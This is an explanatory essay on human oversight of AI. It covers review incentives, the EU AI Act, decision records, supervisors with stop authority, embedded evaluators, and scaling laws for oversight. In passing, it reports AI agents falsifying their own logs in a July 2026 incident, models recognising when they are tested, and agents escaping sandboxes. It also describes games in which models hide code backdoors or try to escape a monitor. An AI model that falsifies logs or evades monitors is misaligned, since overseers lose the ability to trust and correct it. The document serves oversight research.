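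To justify the system, the agency would first separate decisions that follow a rule from those that need discretion. Checking whether a claimant's income exceeds a fixed limit can be automated if the records are good, but people should decide whether to make an exception for someone in hardship. The agency would then randomly assign caseworkers to review the same files with or without the system's proposals, and compare their errors. If caseworkers do just as well without the proposals, the system isn't justified.

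An elected council could then choose among options it can understand. A stricter caseworker would halve the wrongful stoppages but double the unjustified payments. Three caseworkers who decide by majority could reduce both, but the agency would have to pay for more than twice as much reading. Council members don't need to know statistics to say how many unjustified payments they would accept to prevent one family from losing its income by mistake.

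Appeals are more useful here than in an office that reviews software changes, because people notice when their benefits stop. If 6 of the 10 people wrongly refused appeal and the appeals panel decides 80% of their cases correctly, about 5 get their benefits back. But if a tenth of the 855 people rightly refused also appeal, only 6 of the panel's 92 cases involve a mistake, and its members could easily start to expect every appeal to fail. The 4 people who don't appeal may be the least able to, and a random re-check is unlikely to reach them.

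Separate bodies with limited powers would share the remaining work. The caseworkers' manager would not test the caseworkers, because the manager looks bad if they fail. An outside auditor on a three-year term would plant known errors and publish the share caught, but could not change the threshold the council set. Having so many bodies costs money, so an agency could reasonably do without most of them for decisions that matter less than a family's income.

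### Oversight that nobody designed as a whole

Hospitals already have many of these checks, though nobody planned them as one system. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) analysed clinical oversight in England and Wales with a framework by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people govern themselves. The framework is a way to identify "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job, written or not. These rules determine who holds which position, who may join or leave, how the group reaches a decision, what information people get, what they gain or lose, which outcomes are possible, and what each person may do.

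This kind of oversight is polycentric, meaning it has several partly independent centres. The General Medical Council licenses and can discipline doctors. Medical colleges set training requirements, courts decide what counts as negligence, and each admitted patient has a named consultant responsible for their care. Consultants also question junior doctors about their reasoning. Morgan and colleagues therefore prefer "team in the loop" to "human in the loop".

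AI can weaken this arrangement without anyone changing a formal rule. A consultant often learns why a junior doctor made a mistake by asking questions, but an error that comes from flawed training data is harder to spot. Consultants also have professional reasons to train junior colleagues, and may have fewer to "train" an AI system. The system may take over routine work that juniors need for practice. The people best placed to question the system may have little influence. A 2022 report for the health service found that the service paid its digital specialists on administrative and clerical grades, and that few of them held senior positions.

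Laux's principles are most certain to help with bad incentives. They are less certain to help with incompetence, which the polycentric account addresses directly through training, licensing and daily questioning. Polycentric oversight can also fail, because juniors may not dare to contradict a consultant and each body may assume that another is watching the AI system. Formal rules could address both weaknesses. Benefits caseworkers often have no licensing body or long apprenticeship, so an agency would have to create some of the structure that medicine already has. Morgan and colleagues' analysis is a broad illustration drawn mainly from published literature, and they call for more empirical research.

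### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amendments of 2026 left its wording unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. The developer must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or do both. These must enable the overseer to:

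- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

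None of this applies yet. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

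A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities instead have a later deadline, which FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives as 2 August 2030 for certain systems. A benefits agency that launches its system before December 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

Article 14 only partly meets Laux's principles. It goes furthest on the competence of first-degree overseers, cell A, but it does not require anyone to test whether they catch errors. The word "effectively" might let a regulator or court ask for such evidence. The article has no provisions on overseers' incentives, doesn't limit how long they serve, and doesn't require an agency to publish how well they perform. When Laux wrote, the European Parliament wanted the article to ensure that thorough investigations would be possible after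 an incident. The adopted version leaves this out and so provides little for second-degree oversight, though other parts of the Act provide for audits and complaints.

Requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can add an on-screen warning, but the agency decides whether the caseworker has 96 seconds or ten minutes for each file.

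The article requires a collective decision only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Laux considers two people too few to improve a group's judgement and would add a third. That is true of majority voting, but requiring both people to confirm a match still reduces wrongful identifications, and avoiding wrongful arrests is worth some missed matches. However, national or EU law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so a police force with a system like Detroit's might need only one person to confirm a match.

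## Named responsibility, independent supervisors and the power to stop

Catching an error helps only if someone who can act on it finds out in time. A second check on a facial recognition match protects nobody if the police can make the arrest regardless of the result. In Google DeepMind's simulated conference, agents accurately reported the fraudulent proofs, but the fraud continued because nobody with the power to stop it was reading the reports.

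Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. These people must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish doesn't have control in this sense, because they lack stop authority, the recognised power to halt the training, release or use of an AI system.

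### From a detected error to a changed decision

Suppose a pharmacist discovers that an AI system's new version of a hospital's dosing software treats children's weights in pounds as kilograms. Five things then have to happen:

1. The pharmacist saves evidence that others can check, such as the faulty line and a test that produces a doubled dose.
2. The pharmacist challenges the release, and the challenge reaches whoever is responsible for it.
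3. That person decides that the objection is right.
4. An engineer stops the release, or switches off the new version if it is already running.
5. The hospital reverses the effects by restoring the old version and finding any children who received the wrong dose.

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, 59% of the errors that people detect end in a full correction (0.9⁵). If the person in charge accepts only half the valid objections, the figure falls to 33%. Making any one of the other steps perfect would then raise it only to 36%, so a hospital in this position would gain little from buying a better error detector.

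The last step determines when the others must happen, because a decision that nobody can reverse has to be stopped before it is carried out. A hospital can restore old software, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take back the copies.

### Decision records

The first measure Rosenbacke and colleagues propose is a written record of every consequential decision, which the organisation starts before anyone acts on it. The record names the people who supplied the evidence, objected, made the decision or overrode a warning. It also covers what the objectors said, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

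"Decision" here includes earlier choices, such as which tests to run or which incidents to class as minor. By the time a company signs off a release, those choices may have made it very hard to refuse. At the hospital, somebody's choice to skip tests on children's records could matter more than the final approval.

An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary of who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone objected, and how it turned out. The objectors' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished for it.

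Objectors must write down their objections before the decision, because an objection written afterward could not have influenced it. Their pay and promotion must not depend on the project going ahead, and the decision maker has to answer them in writing. Aviation adopted a similar rule, that a captain has to respond to a co-pilot's doubt, after the Tenerife collision of 1977, in which a junior officer doubted the captain but didn't insist.

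Some simple arithmetic shows why a name might change the decision itself. Suppose that stopping a release costs *D* in delay and that a faulty release would do harm *H*. If the chance of a fault is *p*, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *D* / *H*.

If a fault would do 100 times as much harm as a delay, the organisation should stop whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. But a manager who bears all the harm from the delay and expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from a fault has no personal reason to stop until the chance exceeds 10%. Naming the manager as responsible for the decision narrows that gap.

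It can also encourage needless stops, as liability for misses alone does. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore have reviewers judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone, so a reasonable decision would pass even if it ended badly.

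An organisation could check whether records have any effect by counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean either alert supervision or sloppy work beforehand. However, managers could inflate the count by accepting trivial objections. It would be harder to fake a drill in which the organisation plants a serious fault in a draft release and lets an outsider watch. The organisation could then record which of the five steps fails and how long the rest take.

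Nobody has yet tested these records at an AI company. The proposal uses fifty older institutions, from juries to flight recorders, as illustrations and does not offer them as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### A register of running agents

An AI agent may act for years on one decision by the person who set it up. For example, a hospital pharmacist might tell an agent to reorder a drug whenever stock runs low. If the pharmacist leaves and the hospital switches to a different drug, the agent keeps ordering the old one, because it stores the instruction but not its purpose.

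Rosenbacke and colleagues would extend the record into a register of agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system has to log what the agent does, because agents can falsify their own logs, as some did in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The paper cites a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running without approval, and only about one in five had a process for retiring them. These figures are rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

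A shorter expiry limit stops abandoned agents sooner but requires more renewals. With a 90-day limit, an agent whose owner has left runs for another 45 days on average. But a hospital with 1,000 agents would have to renew about 11 a day, and staff could soon start renewing without reading, as developers do with permission prompts. A one-year limit cuts renewals to about three a day but lets abandoned agents run for six months on average. The hospital could reasonably give short limits to agents that order drugs and long ones to agents that book meeting rooms.

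### A supervisor who can halt listed actions

The second measure is an independent team inside each company that develops the most capable models. The team would have the same access as employees, funding that the company doesn't control, and authority to halt any action on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest listing three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

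The team would take a concern first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit at each stage. One person would have the power to order a stop. That person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, which the outside body would administer, so that no company paid its own supervisor.

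Three stages of ten days each would take a month. That is reasonable for a dispute about next year's training run but too slow when agents have already left their sandbox, so the proposal includes a short emergency stop that the supervisor can impose at once and only the outside body can extend.

A company could start by publishing a map of who holds each power and who can override it. Giving an outsider the power to stop training or release requires a contract. The first company to sign could be halted while its rivals carried on, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that this power take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. They expect a contract to fail when it is most needed, because a company that could lose years of work to a halt might withdraw or move the work abroad. They think lasting supervision needs a law.

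### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

Bank supervisors are the closest model. The state or the banks, through a levy, pay them. They work with inside information and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally block a dividend, require more capital or withdraw a licence. Supervision by contract also has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

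Funding affects what a checker is willing to report. Arthur Andersen audited and signed the accounts of Enron, an energy company that paid it millions, and both firms collapsed. A supervisor paid by the state or a common fund doesn't lose that salary by reporting bad news.

But independent funding and a set of increasingly strong powers were not enough for the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, to save Credit Suisse. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, FINMA had broad powers, used many of them and had expressed concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening.

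A warning works only if the recipient thinks something worse may follow. If fixing a problem would cost a bank 10 million francs and an order would cost it 100 million, the bank has a financial reason to act on a warning only if it thinks the chance of an order is above 10%. Each warning that isn't followed by an order probably lowers the bank's estimate of that chance.

A supervisor's strongest power may also be too destructive to use. Withdrawing a bank's licence can cause the collapse that the supervisor is trying to prevent, so a supervisor that can only send letters or close the bank may keep sending letters. The supervisor of an AI company would have the same difficulty if the only stop it could order was a halt to all of the company's work. Sending one group of agents back to the sandbox is a smaller step, and the supervisor could take it on weaker evidence.

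### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator had full legal power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it let Boeing check much of its own work. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the regulator grounded the aircraft only after the second.

In this case the weakness was in finding faults, which has to happen before anyone can escalate them. A regulator can't use its power to stop a product over a fault it doesn't know about, and this one had left much of the search to a company with a commercial interest in finding few. Delegating the search has a practical basis, since a manufacturer's engineers usually know the product best. AI companies likewise usually know their systems better than anyone who inspects them.

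NASA uses a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software whose failure could kill astronauts. A company's internal safety team may have technical independence because it chooses its own tests, but still lack managerial and financial independence if it reports to the executive who wants to ship and depends on that executive for money.

### The stop cord

On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. Offshore oil rigs and nuclear plants have similar arrangements, called stop-work authority. The person who sees the fault can stop the work, so the finding doesn't have to pass through several managers first. Of the three older institutions, this one has the shortest escalation path and the least independent funding, since the company employs everyone who can pull the cord.

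Protection from punishment matters as much as the cord. A worker who expects to lose a bonus for a mistaken stop will pull the cord only when certain, and by then the faulty part may be several stations further on. Managers can tolerate mistaken stops because the line can soon restart. Halting a large training run for a month costs far more, so an AI company is unlikely to give every engineer that power. It could let any engineer pause an agent or delay a release by a day, and reserve longer stops for the supervisor.

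### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problems behind the July incident at OpenAI, because they arose much earlier in development.

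In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, so they can't hold shares in the company. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of its conclusions.

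Anthropic can, however, redact evidence from METR's reports. METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November and examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but must rely on METR's account of what it showed.

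OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls and whether anyone would notice if models subverted them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

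Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The four assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

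These arrangements provide much of the access that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, and partly meet their aims for funding. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. An evaluator who takes no money still needs the company's permission to return. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop anything. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the effort may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions.

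An evaluator that can't stop a company can still influence it by publishing an opinion. In Sweden, a council of senior judges gives a public opinion on proposed laws before parliament votes. The council can't block a bill, but a government that ignores its opinion has to do so openly. An AI evaluator would have similar influence if the company had to wait for its opinion before each major step and then respond in public.

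### The White House deadlines and the European Commission's powers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

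The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

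Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every company for a named decision maker, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. The December commitments include dates but set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company could hire an auditor and still ignore the audit. The board committee could matter most, because a company's board can give orders to its executives.

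The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. The EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can go further and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't end this oversight by leaving a contract, because it is set in law.

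The Commission's powers are narrower than those Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably can't halt a training run, and its power over models that a company uses only internally is uncertain. A recall also can't retrieve published weights.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

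OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not made the details public. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

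The researchers dispute this. Korbak reports being told orally that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was the job. Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email, but says that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that the IT department never completed a request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking to the press and say they fear the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or narrow what outside auditors can see.

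OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst of those fears has not come true. The public evidence doesn't show which account of the dismissals is right. Confidentiality rules are legitimate in a company whose secrets could help attackers, and employees can break them whatever their views on safety. But colleagues who can't see the reasons for the dismissals may conclude that working closely with an outside evaluator puts their jobs at risk, even if that was not why the three were dismissed.

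An independent body could read the confidential file and publish only whether the dismissal was connected to a safety concern. If OpenAI's account is right, the finding would clear the company without exposing secrets. In the US nuclear industry, federal rules protect workers who raise safety concerns, so their protection doesn't depend only on the employer's word.

### Who can stop an AI system today

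| Who | Powers | Able to stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's chief executive and board | Direct all work | Yes |
| Safety staff | Object, and use whatever powers the company has given them | Only if the company allows it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Inspect, and publish with redactions | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Audit, on terms still to come | The accord gives them no such power |
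| The European Commission | Evaluate, order changes, fine, restrict sales | Yes, on the EU market |

The people with the broadest power find it hard to use. The leaders of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no company that had said who outside the company could stop anything. The agreements OpenAI signed in November have not changed that.

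Others have indirect influence. A cloud provider could make supervision a condition of renting out its computers, and a hospital could refuse to buy from a developer that has no supervisor. That would put pressure on a company over months, which is too slow to stop an agent that is already breaking into someone's servers.

### Mistaken stops and captured supervisors

A supervisor with the power to stop work will sometimes stop safe work. Suppose a company takes 20 major steps a year, one of them unacceptable, and the supervisor is as accurate as the office's reviewer, who catches 80% of bad proposals and blocks 10% of good ones. The supervisor will wrongly stop about two good steps a year. If each stop lasts 13 weeks, the company will lose about 25 weeks a year to mistaken stops.

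An emergency stop followed by a second opinion causes much less delay. Suppose the supervisor's stop lasts one week, and an outside body then decides whether to extend it to 13 weeks and is right 90% of the time. Mistaken stops then delay work by about 4 weeks a year. But the chance of the bad step going ahead rises from 20% to 28%, because the outside body sometimes lifts a stop that was right. For a step that nobody can reverse, the company might accept the longer delays instead.

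The same arrangement protects against someone who stops the system while confused, under pressure or acting on forged evidence, because one person can stop it but can't keep it stopped alone. Nuclear forces apply the principle to starting an action, by requiring two officers to turn separate keys before anything irreversible happens, so that either can prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat letting a system run faster than people can respond as a decision of this kind.

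Capture is harder to solve, because the people who understand these systems well enough to supervise them have often worked for an AI company or will want to. Paying supervisors from a common fund means the company no longer pays them directly, but they may still hope to work there. Rosenbacke and colleagues add fixed terms, a waiting period before a supervisor can join the company, and a public list of everything the company refused to show. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a law to keep companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. Developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, through a system that rates and assigns evaluators.

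Small developers would struggle more than large ones to pay for all this, since much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. Shared supervisors and lighter rules for less capable models would help. The largest companies should not write those rules, because they would benefit if the rules kept competitors out.

A captured supervisor rarely has to approve anything outrageous, because it can keep asking questions and never issue an order, which looks much like patience from outside. The outside body should review the supervisor's decisions not to act as well as its orders to stop. For each serious concern still open after its time limit, the supervisor would have to explain in writing why it had not taken stronger action, and name the person who decided to wait.

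## How oversight weakens as the overseen AI becomes more capable

A supervisor with the power to stop a release still has to recognise a bad one. That gets harder as the capability gap, the amount by which the AI system's ability exceeds its overseer's, grows. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, let weaker overseers supervise more capable AI systems, usually with AI help. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well such methods work as the gap widens.

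### Rating the overseer and the overseen

The researchers set up games between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both roles. The researchers gave each model a separate rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's is 400*x*, the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10ˣ).

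A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the games. One rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The researchers measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill in any one game to follow general capability in three stages. While a model is too weak to understand the game, small gains in capability don't improve its play. Skill then rises linearly with capability until the model plays perfectly, after which extra capability doesn't help. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed this pattern. The researchers then fitted lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely.

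| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | A judge without the source text decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
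| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change |

The debate result held on three of four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither side's rating changed much. In the code game, where overseers appear to do worst, more capable Houdinis won more often only because more of their hidden faults worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

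### Overseeing in steps

An overseer might handle a large capability gap by dividing it into stages. In nested oversight, a trusted system checks a slightly more capable one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose that skill rises point for point with general capability in both roles, and that a Guard has a head start of *A* points over an equally capable Houdini. Crossing a gap of *D* points in *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

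1/(1 + 10ˣ)ⁿ, where *x* = (*D*/*n* − *A*)/400.

The table applies this formula to a gap of 1,000 points.

| Guard's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 400 points | 3% | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| 800 points | 24% | 72% | 85% | 85% |

Overseeing in steps helps a great deal if the overseer can usually beat a system as capable as itself. Otherwise, each extra step mostly adds another chance to fail.

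Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their fitted lines and estimated that, with the best number of steps, oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate as having the highest success rate of the four. But a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, so the debate figure is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. A player who acts at random almost never wins the other three games.

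All of these percentages were calculated, not measured. The strongest and weakest models in the study were 274 rating points apart, so the researchers never observed a 400-point gap and instead assumed that the lines would continue straight. They also tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which treats the steps as independent. But successive overseers could share a blind spot, particularly since models' errors seem to grow more alike as the models improve.

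The games also leave out much of what oversight involves. Nested oversight must turn a Houdini into a trustworthy Guard at every step, and beating the Houdini doesn't do that. In the code game, a Guard that called every program suspicious would have had a perfect score, because the score ignores false alarms. The models acted as adversaries because their instructions told them to, and the best of them dates from early 2025. Most Guards also lacked institutional help, such as people with other evidence or a record of earlier errors.

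The comparison of slopes is more useful than the percentages. Overseers should prefer kinds of checking in which extra capability helps the checker more than the system it checks. To identify these, a review office could test last year's and this year's AI reviewers on known errors from both years' AI systems. If this year's reviewer catches a smaller share of this year's errors than last year's reviewer caught of last year's, the office's oversight is weakening.

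Even a high success rate can be too low if one failure is permanent. If each new generation of AI systems has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of no failures so far drops below half at the seventh generation.

### What a check is worth when errors are rare

More capable AI systems usually make fewer mistakes on a given task. That is good for everyone who depends on the output, but it also reduces what an overseer gains by looking. A check is worth its cost only if

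error rate × catch rate × harm > cost of the check.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and each error would do $10,000 of harm. If the AI system errs 5% of the time, a check is worth $400. If it errs 0.01% of the time, the same check is worth $0.80. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour and spends 96 seconds on each output costs about $1.07 per check, so the company would lose money on each check at the lower error rate.

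False alarms can make review a net loss even when the review itself is free. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable outputs and each mistaken block costs $100, false alarms cost about $10 per output reviewed. When the AI's error rate is 0.1%, review prevents only $8 of harm per output.

A company could use this arithmetic to stop checking too early. People tend to give more important work to AI systems that make fewer mistakes, so the harm from each error may rise as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 0.01%, a check is worth $800 if an error would cost $10 million.

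The company may also be wrong about the error rate. Suppose the AI system still errs in 5% of its outputs, but its errors become so hard to spot that the reviewer catches only 20% of them instead of 80%. The reviewer then finds errors in 1% of outputs instead of 4%, and the system looks four times better to a manager who counts only the errors found. Before cutting back on review, the company should have specialists examine a random sample of outputs much more thoroughly than the usual check allows.

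### Paying people to look for rare errors

Reviewers may skip even worthwhile checks, because someone who accepts every output from a reliable AI system without reading it will almost always be right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem in 2025 and named it the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends their result. If an employer can't observe effort and pays for accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it rises as the AI improves.

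Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at $1, the check catches 80% of errors, and the company pays the reviewer a bonus for each correct final output. The check improves the reviewer's chance of a bonus only if the AI has made an error that the check would catch. To make the check worthwhile, the bonus therefore has to be at least $1 / (0.8 × the AI's error rate).

| AI's error rate | Value of a check to the company | Bonus for each correct output |
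|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $25 |
| 1% | $80 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $1,250 |
| 0.01% | $0.80 | $12,500 |

The company pays this bonus on nearly every output, because nearly every output is right. Once the error rate drops below about 1.25%, the bonuses cost more than the harm they prevent. At a 1% error rate, a check would take $1 of effort and prevent $80 of harm, but the company would have to pay at least about $125 in bonuses to get it done. Fining reviewers for each error they miss would cost the company less, but at the lowest error rate the fine would also have to be $12,500, which few reviewers could pay.

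Yin and colleagues proved that every payment scheme based only on accuracy has this problem, including random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with coworkers. More complicated schemes might slow the rise. For a worker who cares only about average pay, the minimum they proved for schemes in general grows with the logarithm of one divided by the error rate. As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.01%, that minimum roughly triples, while the bonus in the table grows 500-fold.

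Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. Suppose the company makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random 5% of outputs and pays $25 for each one the reviewer corrects. A careful check then earns the reviewer $1 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × $25), which is enough to cover the effort, and it costs the company $1 no matter how rarely the AI makes mistakes on its own.

Planted errors keep the price of attention down, but they don't make a check more valuable. At an error rate of 0.01%, the company would still pay $1 to prevent $0.80 of harm. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes so that reviewers don't recognise the planted errors, but a much more capable system may make mistakes unlike its predecessors'. Their experiments used simulated reviewers, so they don't show how people would respond.

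Tests with people suggest that incentives help but have drawbacks. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that rewarded people for thinking about the AI's advice improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the work took more mental effort, people finished fewer tasks, and some relied less on the AI even where it was clearly better than they were.

According to Wharton, a company that finds vigilance too expensive may instead limit its use of AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. In an earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an employer who wants a person to make an effort likewise invests less in the AI's reliability. Choosing a less reliable AI may suit the employer, but it would be hard to justify to a patient harmed by an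 error that a better system would have avoided.

Overseers would do better if they knew where the AI fails. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in as a skill in its own right. Suppose an AI system errs on 0.1% of outputs, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 1% of cases. Its error rate on those cases is 10%, so checking one of them is worth $800, and overseers need to read only a random sample of the rest.

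### Overconfidence and lost practice

How carefully people review an AI's work depends on how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects done with AI. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI raises total output, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, a more capable version can lower total output over some range of capability. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

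In the review office, more bad proposals can get through even when the AI system becomes more accurate. The original system sent 50 bad proposals in every 1,000, and the reviewer missed 10. Suppose a new version sends only 20, but the reviewer believes it is almost perfect and starts to skim. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, 12 bad proposals get through instead of 10. The office benefits from the new version only if the reviewer still catches more than half of the bad proposals. It should therefore tell reviewers the system's measured error rate before they form their own impression.

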